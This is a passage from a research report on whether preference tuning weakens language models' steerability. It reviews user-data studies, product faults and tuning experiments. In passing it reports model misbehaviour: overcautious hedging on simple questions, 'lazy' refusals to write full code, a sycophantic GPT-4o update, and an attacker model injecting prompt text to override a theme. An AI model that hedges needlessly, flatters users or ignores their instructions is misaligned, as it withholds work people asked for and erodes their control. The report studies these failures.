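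Labellers can also pass on habits that make a model worse at following plain requests. InstructGPT sometimes gave long, hedged answers to simple questions. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately. Ouyang and colleagues had told labellers to reward epistemic humility, and suspect that the reward model learned this guideline and applied it too widely.

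### Adding standing instructions and personas

InstructGPT's reinforcement learning scored one answer at a time. Users of later products also wanted consistency through a long conversation, such as keeping the same tone or staying in character, so developers put those demands into the preference data.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on those models, describes in its section on steerability how annotators wrote system prompts, mainly about length, format, tone and persona. They then talked with the models and judged how consistently each one followed the system prompt throughout the conversation. One sample prompt sets up a cheerful meal planner for a family of two adults, three teenagers and two preschoolers. The planner should cover two or three days at a time, depending on what the user wants, and assume three if the user doesn't say. The model therefore has to follow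 the developer's standing instruction while still letting the user adjust it.

Meta used these judgements to train the reward model, and also in DPO, supervised fine-tuning and rejection sampling. Rejection sampling generates several answers to a prompt and keeps the best-scoring ones for training.

The annotators had written the instructions themselves, so unlike InstructGPT's labellers, they did not have to guess what a stranger wanted. This training also covers some of the requests where spillover should do the most damage, those that ask the model to depart from its usual manner. It cannot cover all of them, because an annotator who invents a persona will probably choose one that is fun or useful to talk to, and a user may want a drearier one.

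### Persona-steered writing

*Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) tested models on requests that go against a stereotype. Each persona combined a demographic group with an opinion, for example a political liberal who supports higher military spending. The opinions came from Pew Research Center surveys, which also showed whether each opinion was typical or unusual for the group. Each model wrote 50 statements per persona, for about 105,000 in all. GPT-4 classified each statement as supporting the requested opinion or its opposite, and its labels closely matched those of human raters on a sample of 1,200.

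Models with supervised fine-tuning alone took the requested side in 81.1% of statements, compared with 87.8% for models tuned with DPO and 90.3% for those tuned with RLHF. The table gives the results for political personas. It also shows how varied each model's statements were, measured as the average distance in meaning between its statements for the same persona, across all the personas in the study.

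| Model | Tuning | Typical opinion | Unusual opinion | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 7B | Supervised only | 90.0% | 63.8% | 0.52 |
| Tülu 2 7B | DPO | 93.5% | 69.5% | 0.43 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | RLHF | 93.4% | 78.7% | 0.35 |
| Tülu 2 70B | Supervised only | 86.3% | 75.6% | 0.54 |
| Tülu 2 70B | DPO | 90.6% | 81.5% | 0.48 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | RLHF | 94.1% | 78.5% | 0.42 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Not compared by method | 100.0% | 83.5% | 0.19 |

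The Tülu rows are the cleanest comparison, because Meta tuned Llama 2-Chat on different data. For political personas, DPO helped more with unusual opinions than with typical ones, at both model sizes. It also raised the scores for unusual opinions in the race and gender categories. One would expect the opposite if tuning mainly made the model's habits harder for users to override.

Variety fell at the same time, perhaps partly because of how the study scored success. A statement passes if it leans towards the requested opinion, so a model that repeats the opinion in nearly the same words 50 times gets a perfect score. The tuned models are better for someone who wants one speech by a hawkish liberal, but may well be worse for a researcher who wants to simulate 50 different ones.

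The gains were also uneven: RLHF helped more with opinions common among liberals and women than with those common among conservatives and men. Liu and colleagues warn that tuning a model towards certain values may limit how far users can steer it away from those values. This is close to what the critics predict, but the study found a smaller gain rather than a loss. The study included no untuned base model, and its models date from 2023. Scores from each training stage of open models give a fuller test.

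### Whether narrower answers lose content

Critics often cite the sameness of tuned models' answers as a sign that tuning has damaged the models. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) examined what tuning had removed. They compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with its chat version on 434 questions about contested topics and 50 open-ended requests for advice, suggestions or opinions.

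The chat model's answers to a given question did resemble one another more than the base model's. On the contested questions, the average overlap in vocabulary between two answers rose from 0.17 to 0.36, but the answers were also about eleven times as long. The base model mostly answered yes or no, and its verdict varied between tries. The chat model set out both sides in a single answer nearly every time.

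Lake and colleagues describe this as a shift from distributional to Overton pluralism. A model has distributional pluralism if its answers vary across repeated tries the way opinions vary across a population, and Overton pluralism if a single answer covers the range of reasonable views. To check whether the shift had lost useful content, they sampled five base-model answers for each chat answer and had GPT-4 rate how helpful each base answer was and how much of its content the chat answer already covered. Base answers with new content were mostly unhelpful, and helpful base answers mostly repeated points from the chat answer.

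They then tried to get the base model to imitate the chat model through prompting alone. The prompt included a few well-chosen examples and a short summary of the intended answer. On the open-ended questions, the best of five base-model attempts overlapped with a chat answer about as much as two chat answers overlapped with each other (0.33 against 0.34). This fits OpenAI's description of tuning as unlocking capabilities the base model already had.

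The study is good evidence that a drop in variety need not mean a loss of information, at least for small models answering questions in English. It is weaker evidence about steerability, because the questions included no unusual requests. A user who wants the case for only one side has to ask for it, and Lake and colleagues did not test how well the chat model would then leave out the other. They showed that prompting can make a base model behave like the tuned one, but the dispute over steerability is about whether prompting can recover the base model's behaviour from the tuned one.

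### Narrow defaults and the user's power to override them

Neither side denies that tuning narrows a model's default answers. In *Pluralistic Alignment*, a guest lecture at Stanford, Sorensen (2025) gave the example of picking a random number. People tend to feel that 7 is the most random choice, so tuned models pick 7 almost every time. He also called instruction-following, which post-training improves, "a form of steerability".

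Defenders dispute that a narrow default stops users from steering a model. The most direct evidence comes from Liu and colleagues, who gave each model the original survey questions to find its default opinion, then checked whether it was easier to steer towards that opinion than towards the opposite one. It was in 51.5% of cases, close to the 50% expected by chance. How strongly a model favoured an answer in the survey explained under 2% of the variation in steerability. Multiple-choice answers are only one kind of default, but a strong link between defaults and steerability should have shown up in this test.

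The defenders' case is weaker for requests that call for a spread of answers. A single answer can satisfy a user who asks for "any number but 7", but a user who wants a fair random number, or a hundred survey responses that vary as real people's do, needs the model's answers to vary. A model that nearly always gives the same answer cannot provide this, so its narrow default is itself a failure to follow the instruction. These requests are a small part of everyday use, but they matter a good deal to people who use models to simulate populations or generate data.

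### Steerability without preference tuning

If models learn compliance from training on prompts that call for it, human comparisons may not be essential. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) built steerability into a model during pretraining, without preference tuning, in *Steerable by Design*.

Their method, conditional pretraining, gives the model a second input besides the text. They used a sparse autoencoder to break another language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of them recognisable topics or styles, and grouped these features into 844 units. Each stretch of training text came with a list of some units present in it and some absent from it, which the model learned to use in predicting the text. At 15% of the breaks between stretches, they replaced the next stretch with text from elsewhere, so the preceding words were a poor guide and the model had to rely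 on the list. The part of the network that writes text can read this second input but cannot alter it.

Castillo and colleagues then fine-tuned the finished model, Mancelle-3B, with supervised learning on data that included 361,000 conversations in which the answer worked in an arbitrary theme. To measure the effect of these conversations alone, they also used them to train Pythia-2.8B, an ordinary open model of similar size, with a written instruction in the prompt instead of the control channel. In the test, the models had to answer everyday questions in terms of an unrelated theme, for example explaining why Kobe beef is so expensive in terms of loans and mortgages. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the theme.

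When prompted for the theme, Pythia scored 0.45 before training on the themed conversations and 1.61 afterwards, compared with 1.31 for Mancelle-3B. Castillo and colleagues note that the test favoured the prompt-trained model because its instructions took the same form in training and testing. Even so, the improvement came from supervised examples alone, which suggests that a model most needs practice at departing from its default, and preference tuning is one way to provide it.

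Mancelle-3B kept to its theme more reliably when text in the prompt worked against it. Castillo and colleagues trained an attacker to add text to the user's question that would remove the theme while keeping the answer fluent. The attacker removed 21 of the 47 themes that the prompt-trained model had expressed, but only 2 of the 37 that Mancelle-3B had expressed. A pair of smaller models, matched in size and training data, showed the same advantage for the control channel. Mancelle-3B scored slightly lower than the tuned Pythia on general knowledge (35% against 39% on the MMLU test), which Castillo and colleagues attribute to repeating its training text nearly ten times.

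That robustness helps whoever sets the control channel. The attacker's text entered through the prompt, where ordinary users also write their requests. If a developer set the channel and a user asked for something else, the same design could make the model harder for the user to steer.

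## The view that users and products changed, not steerability

On a third view, complaints about ignored instructions are usually accurate, but preference tuning did not cause the problem. Users may now ask for more, or the company may have changed the software around the model. Sometimes the company intends the model not to do what the user asks. If changes in users and products explain most of the complaints, older and newer versions should follow ordinary instructions about equally well when given the same prompts and settings.

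### More users, with different requests

ChatGPT had more than 100 million weekly users a year after its launch in November 2022. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) counted almost 350 million after two years and more than 700 million by the end of July 2025. The figure reached 1.2 billion in September 2026, according to a Russian news agency (ПРАЙМ, *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек*, 2026). Growth like this multiplies complaints even if nothing else changes. If one user in 10,000 posts about an ignored instruction each week, 100 million users write 10,000 posts and 1.2 billion write 120,000.

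The tasks people use ChatGPT for have also changed. Chatterji and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, had a language model classify one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations on ChatGPT's consumer plans. The table shows how use changed over a year.

| | Mid-2024 | Mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Messages per day | 451 million | 2,627 million |
| Unrelated to work | 53% | 73% |
| Writing and editing | 36% | 24% |
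| Seeking information | 14% | 24% |
| Technical help, including code | 12% | about 5% |
| Images and other media | 2% | just over 7% |
| Asks for information or advice ("asking") | about 46% | 52% |
| Asks for a finished piece of work ("doing") | about 46% | 35% |

The users also became more varied. In the first months after launch, about 80% of active users whose first names suggested a gender had masculine names, but by June 2025 that share was 48%. Use also grew faster in poorer countries.

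OpenAI's later figures continue the trend. *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) reports that users over 35 sent a growing share of messages, and *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that this share rose by more than ten percentage points in a year in France and Czechia. By June 2026, more than half of active users mainly used a language other than English, according to *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). Language could matter for steerability, since InstructGPT often answered in English when the instruction was in another language. If current models still follow instructions less reliably in Uzbek or Burmese, two of the languages whose share of users has grown fastest, the overall failure rate would rise as those users joined.

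But the change in requests up to mid-2025 should, if anything, have reduced complaints. The share of "asking" messages rose, and someone who asks a question usually sets fewer conditions than someone who wants a finished email or a working program. Chatterji and colleagues also used a model to classify whether each user seemed satisfied, based on the user's next message. "Asking" messages got better reactions than "doing" messages. Technical help, which had only 2.7 good reactions for every bad one, shrank as a share of use. The growing share of requests involving images and other media should have had the opposite effect, since they had only 1.7 good reactions for every bad one.

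*From asking to doing* reports that people are more than twice as likely to ask ChatGPT for a finished piece of work when using it for their jobs as they are otherwise. This is the main figure behind the title, which suggests that the earlier trend has since reversed. But the figure compares work and other use in the same period, so it doesn't show that "doing" has grown as a share of all messages.

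The share of work-related ChatGPT messages fell mostly because existing users began using it for other things. This better supports the explanation that existing users changed their habits than the explanation that inexperienced new users write vague prompts and then blame the model.

None of this research counts how many instructions people put in a prompt or how often the model follows them. The figures also leave out business accounts and the API, which developers use to build their own products, although many of the most detailed complaints come from developers. So the data show that the mix of users changed a great deal, but not that this made failures more common. Measuring that requires separating the effect of the change in users from the effect of changes in the model.

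### Experience and rising expectations

A person's own use changes with time. OpenAI followed a sample of people who opened accounts between October 2025 and May 2026. Six months after signing up, they sent 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. (The number of kinds a person has tried can only go up, so the doubling is less striking than it sounds.)

Heavier use alone produces more failures. If a model fails to follow 2% of requests, a user who makes 10 requests a day sees a failure about every five days. At 15 requests a day, she sees one about every three days, though the model is no worse.

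Experienced users may also give more instructions at once. Suppose a model follows each instruction 95% of the time, and its failures are independent. A user with one custom instruction gets a fully compliant answer 95% of the time, but a user with ten gets one only about 60% of the time. As she adds instructions, she could easily conclude that the model has become worse at following them, even if it hasn't changed.

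Expectations are harder to measure. Someone who has seen a model keep to a word limit for a month will notice when it doesn't, whereas a new user may be pleased with any answer. Chatterji and colleagues found that people in every sign-up group sent more messages over time, and attributed this both to better models and to users slowly discovering what the models could do. Both would tend to raise expectations, but we can't tell from message counts whether they did.

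User reactions in ChatGPT conversations provide some evidence against a general rise in disappointment, and against the idea that the product was getting worse for most people. Good reactions were about three times as common as bad ones in late 2024 and more than four times as common by July 2025. But the measure depends on what users write next, so it misses anyone who gives up and closes the window. Flattery may also raise the ratio, and the period includes OpenAI's sycophantic GPT‑4o update of April 2025.

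### Product changes without new tuning

The model is only one part of a product like ChatGPT or Claude. Changes to the system prompt, routing or memory can alter the product's answers without any new tuning. For example, a user who once asked for short replies may get one because of memory, even though she now wants detail. Many recent models also reason in writing before they answer, and a company can change how much they reason. A model that reasons less may be less likely to check its draft against a long list of instructions.

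The best-known dispute over an apparently unchanged model began in late 2023, when users complained that GPT‑4 had become lazy. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4*, many complaints were about code and GPT‑4 Turbo, then the newest version. On 8 December OpenAI (2023) replied from ChatGPT's account on X that it had not updated the model since 11 November, that the laziness was not intentional, and that it was looking into a fix. One user answered that the model was also "less willing to follow instructions" and less able to stay in a role. Another asked whether expectations had risen or people were using it for a wider range of tasks. A third had got around the problem by telling ChatGPT that he had no fingers and needed the whole text written out.

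This episode is weak evidence that users imagine declines, though people sometimes cite it as proof. OpenAI's reply rules out only changes made after 11 November, so the update on or before that date could have caused the problem. In a follow-up that Search Engine Roundtable reproduced, the company added that "only a subset of prompts may be degraded" and that customers and staff could take a long time to notice such patterns. A four-week delay between an update and a wave of complaints fits that explanation well. OpenAI also later treated the laziness as something to fix. In February 2024 its chief executive said that GPT‑4 should now be much less lazy, as Nagpaul (2024) reported in *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*.

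Laziness is also not always a loss of steerability. A model that leaves gaps in a program when nobody asked for the complete code has a worse default. It fails to follow an instruction only if the user asked for all of it. The user who said he had no fingers should not have needed that trick, but he could still get what he wanted by asking differently, so the model still had the ability.

Anthropic's case is clearer. In August 2025 users began reporting worse answers from Claude, and Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traced the reports to three faults in the systems that run the models:

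- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. A routine change to the way Anthropic spread its traffic then made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%.
- From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally made very unlikely tokens likely. A user who wrote in English might find Thai or Chinese characters in the reply.
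- Also in late August, new code exposed a fault in the software that translates Anthropic's programs for Google's TPU chips. A model picks each token from a list of likely candidates, and the fault sometimes removed the likeliest one. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

The routing fault also affected users unevenly. Once a conversation had reached the wrong kind of server, follow-up messages tended to go there too, so one person could have repeated problems while another noticed none. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.

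These faults made answers worse without any new tuning, and a model that drops its most likely next word can fail to follow an instruction as easily as it can write faulty code. However, Anthropic did not measure instruction-following separately. Its engineers had fixed most of the damage by mid-September, so faults like these could explain a month of worse answers but not a decline over several years.

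The same episode is also a reason to take complaints seriously. Anthropic's own tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and the company's privacy rules limited how closely engineers could examine the failed conversations. The early reports looked like the usual variation in feedback, but their growing number led the company to investigate.

### When the company intends the model not to comply

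Some failures to do what the user asks are deliberate. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks a developer's instructions above a user's. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow "the letter and spirit" of the higher-ranked one, according to *Our approach to the Model Spec*. For example, a cooking site's developer might restrict its chatbot to food, in an instruction the user can't see. If the chatbot declines to help with her tax return, she is likely to think it ignored her, although it did what the Spec requires.

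Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, explains that users can override some of the Spec's principles only by saying so explicitly, while others, called guidelines, are weak defaults that a hint can override. A hint may therefore fail to change the model's behavior when an explicit instruction would succeed.

OpenAI revised the Spec on 29 October 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, argues that models increasingly need to "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive" and understand what people intend. OpenAI's February 2025 announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, had instead put customizability first among the commitments reinforced by that earlier update.

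The revised text, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, warns that a model that follows instructions only literally will fail in cases the user did not foresee. It also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because this replaces the user's judgement with the model's own. The Spec's example is an angry email that the user might later regret sending. The model may say so, but it should not treat its guess about what she will eventually decide as a decision she has already made.

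Suppose an applicant asks for a cover letter of exactly 200 words and pastes in an advertisement that sets a limit of 150. A purely literal model writes 200 words without comment, whereas one that follows the revised Spec should mention the limit and let her choose. A model that silently writes 150 words may well serve her purpose, but it also takes the decision away from her. An automatic word count would mark that letter as a failure, which is correct under this report's definition of steerability because she asked for 200.

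Other parts of the revision favour the user. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that OpenAI removed most of its detailed style rules so that style depends more on users' preferences. A new part on context covers the use of memories and past conversations. Under it, according to Mowshowitz, the model should adapt to what it knows about a user without letting that override the details of the current request. The new part also covers discretion. In an example Loupia (2026) describes in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a user who mentioned her pregnancy in another conversation asks ChatGPT to write to her colleagues about changing restaurants. The message should leave out the pregnancy, even though she didn't ask for that.

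Mowshowitz considers the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, with its ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged. The revision is also too recent to explain complaints from 2023 to 2025. It may matter more for future comparisons, because a version trained on the new Spec could score lower than earlier versions on tests of literal compliance even if users were happier with it. The size of any drop depends on training, and Cornelißen quotes OpenAI's admission that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

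### Complaint threads as evidence

Users have complained that one model after another has declined. On OpenAI's developer forum, a page from the thread *Why I Think GPT Is Now Lazy* (2023) links to five related threads about four models.

| Thread | Replies | Views | Last activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT4-Turbo more "stupid/lazy" - It's not a GPT4 | 33 | 11,535 | March 2024 |
| GPT 3.5 Turbo is Lazy when Generating Code | 9 | 1,261 | May 2024 |
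| ChatGPT4o ignoring prompts in instructions box | 13 | 3,626 | July 2025 |
| What is going on with the GPT-5 API? | 39 | 11,997 | September 2025 |
| GPT-5 Coding Feels Downgraded — Please Fix This | 88 | 9,098 | September 2025 |

The number of replies may have grown because ChatGPT had several times as many users in September 2025 as in early 2024, not because each model was worse than the last. The two measures of interest also rank the threads differently, since the thread with the most replies is only third by views. The dates are those of the last post in each thread, so they don't show when the problem began. The forum software chose these threads because they resembled a complaint, so they don't show how many people were satisfied with the same models.

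The threads also mix different problems. Only the one about GPT‑4o clearly concerns standing instructions. The others are about code, laziness or the API, and a complaint that code "feels downgraded" may refer to a loss of ability. Even a thread with a clear title rarely shows whether the model or the product caused the problem. If ChatGPT doesn't follow the text in the instructions box, the product may not have passed it to the model, or the model may have received it and not followed it.

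We can't rank versions by steerability from a count of threads about ignored instructions unless we also know how many people used each version, how many instructions they gave, and how likely they were to complain when one failed. Complaint rates probably vary for other reasons too. People are more likely to post just after a change they didn't ask for, and a popular thread attracts others with similar problems.

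Individual complaints can still be useful. Other people can try to reproduce a complaint if it includes the full prompt, the settings, the date and several answers. A sudden rise in reports is a reason to look for a fault, as Anthropic found. A complaint from a developer who has run the same prompt every day for months is much stronger evidence than one from a user comparing today's chat with a memory of last spring, because a different request or a different user can't explain the change the developer sees.

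### The reply from those who see a real decline

People who think steerability has fallen can accept most of this and still object that when a company deliberately changes its rules and a request stops working, the user loses as much control as if the change were accidental. The objection is fair for requests the company had previously left up to the user. It is weaker for requests that hard rules already covered, since users never controlled those, and it doesn't apply to the cooking site's chatbot, where the developer set the limits from the start.

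The objection also applies to changes in the product. A routing system that sends difficult requests to a weaker model makes ChatGPT less steerable for the user, even though each model is as steerable as before. So the third view can rebut the claim that preference tuning is responsible without rebutting the claim that the product got worse. The two sides are often disputing different claims, because users are complaining about ChatGPT while researchers are arguing about training.

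Developers have also acknowledged that their models sometimes fail to follow instructions, so users' expectations can't be the whole explanation. When OpenAI launched custom instructions, it warned that ChatGPT might overlook them. Its demonstration of GPT‑5.1 showed the older GPT‑5 breaking a plain request for six-word replies. A change in the user mix can't explain that failure, because both models received the same request. These admissions don't show that newer models fail more often than older ones, and in OpenAI's demonstration the newer model did better.

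## What happens to steerability when only the tuning changes

In a training experiment, every tuned copy starts from the same model and answers the same prompts, so differences between users or products can't affect the results. Dierking and colleagues have run the most direct experiment of this kind, and one of their models lost almost all of its steerability on their main test. Open models whose developers publish a score after each training stage show no loss that large. The results are compatible because the training data and the requests were very different.

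### Training a model towards one side

Dierking and colleagues wanted questions on which reasonable people differ, so that neither answer was wrong. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions that GPT‑4 wrote and research students checked. Each question describes an everyday decision and offers two actions, which represent opposite ends of one of Geert Hofstede's six cultural dimensions. One choice is between planning a trip in detail and leaving the itinerary open. Another is between defending your view against a team leader's and deferring to the leader's experience.

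They tuned separate copies of GPT‑4.1 mini, Llama‑3.1 and Gemma‑4 towards each end of each dimension, which makes twelve runs per model. In a run towards predictability, for example, the favoured answer was always the planned trip or its equivalent. All three models received supervised fine-tuning, GPT‑4.1 mini also received DPO, and Llama‑3.1 also received RLHF. They trained on 1,417 questions and tested on the other 1,536, which included every question about work or family.

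Each copy then took three tests. The default test gave the question with no hint of which side to take. The steering test added a principle, such as putting personal choice first, and told the model to follow it without exception, even if it would otherwise recommend something else. The recognition test asked only which of the two actions matched the principle. To pass a steering or recognition question, a copy had to answer correctly for both of two opposing principles, given separately. A copy that always picked the same action would therefore score zero, and random guessing would score about 25%.

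The table shows the averages for Llama‑3.1 after supervised fine-tuning and after a later repair. The first figure is 50% because it averages runs steered towards each end. In the free-form rows, the model wrote a few sentences instead of choosing an action, and a language model rated their position from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral.

| Test | Before tuning | After tuning | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
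| Takes the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows both principles when told to | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognises the matching action for both | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Free-form default (7 = trained side) | 4.00 | 6.09 | 5.44 |
| Free-form steering (7 = requested side) | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

Most of the loss in multiple-choice steerability came early, with a fall from 88% to 27% after 48 updates, each on a single question. The loss was just as complete on work and family, which did not appear in training, so the copies had come to favour one value wherever it was at stake rather than simply memorising answers. Steerability also fell faster when the training went against the starting model's leaning.

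### Preference tuning under weak and strong pressure

With DPO, steerability changed sharply while the default barely moved. Dierking and colleagues varied $\beta$, where a larger value means a weaker drift penalty. At every value, the copies of GPT‑4.1 mini took the trained side on almost every neutral question, but steerability stayed above 80% at $\beta=0.5$ and fell below 25% at $\beta=20$. This pattern fits the exponential solution, in which strong pressure can greatly reduce compliance with little change in the default.

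The RLHF runs on Llama‑3.1 used values of $\beta$ from 5 to 1,000. The reward models typically scored the two answers only a few tenths of a point apart, so these values are less extreme than they sound. With a gap of 0.3, $\beta=5$ multiplies the odds on the favoured answer by about 4.5, and $\beta=50$ by more than three million. The copies took the side they were trained to favour on 52% of neutral questions at $\beta=5$, and on more than 90% for most values of $\beta$ from 50 up. Steerability and recognition declined during training at every setting, and declined faster at higher values of $\beta$.

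These RLHF scores are less reliable than the supervised ones. The test compares the probabilities a model gives the letters A and B as its first token. After RLHF, the two letters together received less than half of the probability on average at every setting, and only 13% at $\beta=10$, so the test often compared two answers the model was unlikely to give. The supervised result does not depend on this problem, because steerability was no higher than 0.9% in the six supervised runs whose final copies still put at least 80% of the probability on the letters.

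Dierking and colleagues also used RLHF to test whether tuning amplifies a modest majority. They reversed the preferred answer on a random quarter of the training questions. The reward models still learned to score the majority's side higher almost everywhere, and at $\beta=1{,}000$ the tuned copies took that side on 93% of neutral questions, compared with 92% when the labels were unanimous. When they reversed 45% of the answers, the typical reward gap shrank to 0.01 or less, but the copies still took the majority's side 70% of the time. A sizeable minority's view can therefore disappear from a model's default answers, as the critics of pooling predict.

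### Answers in the model's own words

People seldom ask a chat model to reply with A or B. When Dierking and colleagues removed the two options, steerability fell later and much less. The researchers told the supervised copies of Llama‑3.1 to argue against the side the models had learned to favour. The average rating was 6.28 before tuning, 5.94 after 48 updates and 5.12 at the end. Requests to argue for the trained side worked as well as before.

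The gap between multiple-choice and free-form answers is widest after 1,314 updates. The copies then followed both principles on only 0.7% of the multiple-choice questions, but when they were asked to write against their training, their free-form answers had an average rating of 4.89, still on the requested side of neutral. A user who wanted the case for an unplanned holiday would have got a weaker argument than before, but on average it would still have favoured the unplanned holiday. In a smaller test of GPT‑4.1 mini, with 75 answers at each checkpoint, free-form steerability stayed high until the last two checkpoints.

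The RLHF copies again gave a less clear result. Their free-form steerability fell during training to between 4.30 and 5.50, and it fell further under weak pressure (an average of 4.31 at $\beta=10$) than under strong pressure (5.38 at $\beta=1{,}000$). The exponential solution predicts the reverse. At both settings, the judge also rejected about a third of the answers as malformed, so part of the loss may come from general damage to the model rather than a preference for one side.

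### "Can't" and "won't"

Dierking and colleagues distinguish two kinds of steering failure, which may produce the same wrong answer but need different fixes. In a "can't" failure, the model cannot tell which answer fits the user's request. In a "won't" failure, it can tell but gives another answer anyway. Dierking and colleagues counted a failure as "won't" if the model passed the recognition test on the same question, and as "can't" if it failed that test too.

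Most failures were of the "can't" kind. Recognition and steerability fell at similar rates, and steering rarely worked on questions where recognition had failed. To test the link, Dierking and colleagues further trained the supervised copies of Llama‑3.1 that had lost their steerability, using only recognition questions and no steering prompts. A small number of updates raised both measures above 90%. The models' default answers mostly stayed where the earlier training had put them, although in one of the twelve runs the share of answers on the trained side fell to 35%.

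This repair is the most encouraging result in the study because it means a developer can give a model a strong default and still let users override it. The speed of the recovery also suggests that the tuning had made the opposing view hard to reach without erasing it.

The "can't" label may be too strong, because the recognition prompt also instructs the model to set its own preference aside. Random guessing would pass about a quarter of the recognition questions, but the tuned copies passed only 11%, so they must often have picked the same action whichever principle the prompt described. A model that disregards the principle in the steering test may disregard it in the recognition test for the same reason. Copies that failed nearly every multiple-choice question could still argue for the opposing side in free-form answers, which also suggests that the label is too strong. Dierking and colleagues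 note that the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so the repair may partly be practice on a closely related task.

The two measures also moved in opposite directions when the researchers repeated the supervised experiment on political survey questions from the Pew Research Center. They chose 719 questions on which most very liberal Democrats disagreed with most very conservative Republicans, and tuned copies of the model towards one group or the other. Steerability fell from 46% to 31%, while recognition rose from 13% to 33%. Further training on recognition questions then raised steerability to 66%. Recognition training therefore seems to help even when a loss of recognition cannot have caused the drop in steerability.

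### How far the experiment resembles commercial tuning

Every training example in a run favoured the same side, and none asked the model to take the other. Commercial data is more varied, and annotators can reward an answer for following the prompt's instructions. Dierking and colleagues removed that reward on purpose to isolate the effect of a one-sided signal, and they say that the set-up does not describe deployed models. The size of the loss in steerability therefore cannot be used to estimate what happened to ChatGPT or Claude. Each configuration was also trained only once, so the results do not show how much chance contributed.

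The damage also occurred without human judgement. Supervised fine-tuning, which involves no comparisons, produced the 0.9% figure, and in the DPO and RLHF runs the researchers used a rule to choose the preferred answer. So any training that consistently pushes a model one way, not just preference tuning, can make it harder to steer. Preference tuning is still a plausible cause in practice, because it turns a modest majority preference into a consistent push.

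Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to keep the default from narrowing in the first place. The developer chooses a target mix of perspectives, and training adds a penalty for straying from it. In the ideal solution, the frequency of each perspective $s$ is a compromise between what ordinary RLHF would produce and the target $q$:

$$p^{*}(s)\;\propto\;p_{\mathrm{RLHF}}(s)^{1-\alpha}\,q(s)^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\beta}{\beta+\eta}$$

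Here $\eta$ sets the strength of the new penalty, and a smaller $\eta$ pulls the model closer to the target. Suppose a model trained with ordinary RLHF would express one view 98% of the time and the developer wants an even split. With $\eta=\beta$, the odds fall from 49:1 to 7:1, and the rarer view appears in 12.5% of answers instead of 2%. In two trial runs, a practical version of the method moved the model's answers closer to the target on one cultural dimension while a reward model pushed them to one side of another dimension. The method is a remedy for narrow defaults, but Dierking and colleagues leave to future work whether it also protects steerability.

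### Reliance on the prompt rises, then falls

Instruction data with no deliberate slant can also weaken a model's response to its prompt. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and Mistral 7B at intervals during supervised fine-tuning on three public instruction datasets. They used prompts that contradicted what the models had learned in pretraining. Some contained a real person's biography with altered facts, or a passage about invented world events, followed by a question. Others included an instruction to change the ending of a famous quotation, such as finishing "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy" instead of "fonder".

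The quotation task tests steerability in the strict sense because it explicitly requests a departure from the default. Llama 2 7B, trained on the TULU dataset, rose from 40% to 70% on this task and then declined. On the invented events, it rose from 40% to almost 90% and then gradually declined. Across all the tests, its reliance on the prompt rose from about 30% to 60%, then fell to around 35%. Scores on standard benchmarks kept improving long after the decline began, so a developer watching only those benchmarks would have seen no reason to stop tuning.

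Goyal and colleagues trace the fall to training examples in which the supplied text is redundant. If an example says that Emmy loved playing the violin and asks which instrument she played, the model has to read the text to answer, whereas it can answer the same question about Einstein from memory. Examples like Emmy's produce larger errors early in training, so they have the most influence on what the model learns, and it comes to rely on the text. Once the model handles them well, most of the remaining improvement comes from examples like Einstein's, where relying on memory also reduces the error.

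Goyal and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. The fall remained when they removed training facts that overlapped with the test and, according to their summary of the work, when they trained only on the roughly 30% of one dataset whose examples came with supporting text. Telling the model in the prompt to prioritize the text did not prevent it. Adding training examples with altered facts helped, but only on tasks similar to those examples. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) also found, in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, that supervised fine-tuning can reduce a model's ability to use information the user supplies.

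For Llama 2 7B, the final figure of around 35% was still slightly above the starting figure of 30%. Steerability rose sharply during instruction tuning, then fell most of the way back. The result counts as a gain or a loss depending on the checkpoint used for comparison, and the same ambiguity affects any comparison between versions with different amounts of training. No stage of the experiment involved preference tuning.

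### Learning one person's tastes from examples

Models can be steered with examples as well as with written instructions. Sorensen and colleagues compared base and tuned models on more than 90 tasks from over 40 data sources. In many of the tasks, the model predicts a person's next answer from a few earlier ones. Tuned models were significantly less accurate than base models in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in 7. Two of those seven involved predicting which chatbot answer a person would prefer, a task close to what tuned models are trained for.

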